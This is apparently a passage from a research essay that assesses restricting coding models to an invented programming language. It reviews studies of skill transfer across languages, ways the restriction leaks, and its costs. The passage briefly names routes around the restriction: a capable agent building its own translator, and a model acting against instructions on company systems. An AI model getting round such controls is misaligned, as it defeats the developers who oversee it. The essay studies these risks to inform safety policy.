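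Cao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Gemini on the C and C++ flaws. The number of repairs fell from 46 to 26 without repeated attempts, to 30 without the past cases, and to 38 without the investigation. Repeated attempts may matter less in practice than these results suggest, because the system let the model retry against the same tests that decided its score.

The store of past cases came from C and C++ projects, and the researchers apparently used it for Go, JavaScript and Python too. If so, knowledge of C repairs may have helped in languages that look quite different. They did not test those languages without the store, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

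When models that already know the target language fail to repair a vulnerability, it is usually because they cannot locate the flaw. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) attributes roughly 60 to 78% of failures to this, and Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reading GPT-4o's failed repairs. A model that had never trained on Python would also have trouble writing the repair, but it would not have to learn from scratch what a missing check looks like.

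### Persistence with tools

A model can practise working as a coding agent in any language that has an interpreter, and the habits it learns seem to transfer well.

*SWE-Mirror* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the skill of working as an agent from knowledge of the language. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 512 records of agents working in just one language (Go, Rust or JavaScript), and tested them on real bugs in Python projects. The original model fixed 1.0% of the bugs, while the copies trained on Go, Rust and JavaScript fixed 10.2%, 11.3% and 9.4%. The original presumably knew Python already, so the training mainly taught it how to work as an agent. The researchers credit Rust's strict types for the highest score, but the three scores are too close to support much of an explanation.

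*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* used mainly Python for training. Adding a first stage of training on records of agents that could not run code raised the share of Python bugs fixed from 55.7% to 62.2%. The gain was about twice as large on a benchmark of other languages, where the share rose from 30.8% to 44.1%. *SWE-Trail* (2026) also reports that its agents' gains did not match the mix of languages in the training data. The largest gain was in C, which supplied only three of the 300 problems used to collect that data, though the test had just 30 C problems.

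The right tool can also supply some of the missing language knowledge. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares small agents trained only on records from Python projects with agents trained on the same number of records from several languages. The agents had to find the files that a repair would need to change in projects written in seven other languages. With plain text search, the Python-only agents' F1 score was 14.9 points lower (out of 100) than that of the agents trained on several languages. The gap was only 2.1 points with a search tool that takes a description in English and finds matching code in any language. An agent using plain text search has to guess the words and symbols a programmer would have used in the project's language, while the other tool does this itself.

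Some skill with tools doesn't carry over between languages. *SWE-Lego* (2026) points out that each language has its own build systems, test frameworks and ways of managing a project's libraries. A model that had practised only with an invented language's tools would have to learn a mainstream language's tools along with the language. The tools might take longer to learn than the syntax, because projects differ so much in how they use them.

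### Where the restriction leaks

The first problem is English text about programming. A filter can easily recognise a Python file, but a tutorial can teach some Python without containing a whole program, for instance by explaining that indentation shows which lines belong to a loop. Rathi and Radford note that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, as GPT-2 did with French. Removing every document that mentions a mainstream language would also remove many of the best explanations of programming in general, which the restriction is supposed to keep.

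Names and comments are another leak. If the developer translates existing programs, the translations may keep variable names like `total` or `password` and function names taken from Python's libraries. These names give a model a lot of information. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly summarised what a program was for. After the researchers replaced the names without changing the program's structure or behaviour, the model could only describe it line by line.

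To build a security test, Nie and colleagues deleted comments from the Juliet programs and replaced revealing names with random letters, because words such as "good" and "bad" in the function names gave away the answers. A developer could clean the translated code in the same way. But a model trained on the cleaned code might struggle to connect programs with what people want them to do, which would make it less useful in any language.

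A third leak is text that a user gives the model, such as a manual, which helps most if the model can also run code. Security advice drawn from one language can also help with another. *RESCUE* (2025) describes a store of security knowledge drawn from flaws in Python, C and C++. When models could use it while writing Go and JavaScript, their scores on secure-coding tasks rose by 4 to 21 points, even though the store contained nothing specific to those languages. However, the advice was defensive, and the models could already write Go and JavaScript.

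The last leak is the translator, which the developer would need to use the model on existing software. It would have to translate in both directions, because the model would have to read Python projects as well as contribute to them. Anyone who obtained both the model and the translator would have most of what an unrestricted model offers. An outsider could also write a simple translator, like the one for the stack notation, and a capable agent might build one for itself.

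A developer could try to prevent this by making the language very hard to translate. But that would also make the trusted translator harder to build, and its mistakes would end up in the programs customers use. The developer would also have to keep the original programs private, because pairing them with their translations could help a model transfer its skill.

### What the restriction could achieve

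At best, the restriction would gain some time. Mainstream code is fairly easy to remove because most of it is easy to recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that harmful abilities are hard to define and hard to trace to particular training data. Excluding Python files avoids both problems, but it removes legitimate skill along with harmful skill.

A developer might be able to make the gap last longer than filtering alone would. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text without medical articles and regularly added steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Nobody seems to have tried this with code. Making a model worse at predicting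 Python might also make it worse at the language it was trained on, since the two would share loops, functions and algorithms.

The need for retraining could also act as a warning, because someone restoring a model's Python would have to collect data and run a training job, which a company could notice on its own computers. Long Python manuals in prompts would also be unusual if all legitimate work went through the translator. These signs would help against a careless or dishonest employee, or a model misbehaving on the company's own systems, but not after a thief had copied the model elsewhere.

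The restriction would limit a model most if it had no tools. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' Java-only models, for example, solved almost no Python problems unaided. A developer might limit a restricted model considerably as long as it had no access to interpreters, manuals or the translator. But most valuable programming work now involves agents that run code, so the developer would give up much of the model's usefulness.

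### What it would cost

The restriction would make a model less useful where programmers most need help. Most of their work is on existing projects, which contain mainstream code, build scripts, configuration files and calls to libraries. Every part the model had to read would need to be translated first. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is very valuable for legitimate work but can also be misused in cyberattacks. It adds that limiting an ability can hinder a company's commercial aims.

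A model that could not work directly in C or Python would also be a poor choice for defenders who need to repair flaws. Cao and colleagues warn that models have made flaws much easier to find and that repairs are not keeping up.

Producing the training code would be a large job. Translating the 64 billion tokens of Python that Yang and colleagues used into a language as verbose as PyLang would produce roughly 200 to 300 billion tokens. Any libraries those programs call would need translating too. The developer would then have to check the translations, which would be hard because many public programs have no tests or do not run on their own.

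People could not do this by hand, so the developer would need a model that already knows mainstream languages. The restricted model therefore could not be the developer's only coding model, at least at first. A reader of *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* argued that a developer who wanted the restriction for only some uses would have to apply it to all of pretraining, which might double the cost.

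Competitors might not adopt the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but a developer gives up far less by removing a narrow subject than by removing all mainstream code. Someone who wanted help with an attack could also already download a free model that writes good Python, so a single company's restriction would do little to prevent misuse by outsiders. It could do more to limit the harm from the company's own model if that model acted against instructions, because that harm depends on what the model can do and which tools it can reach.
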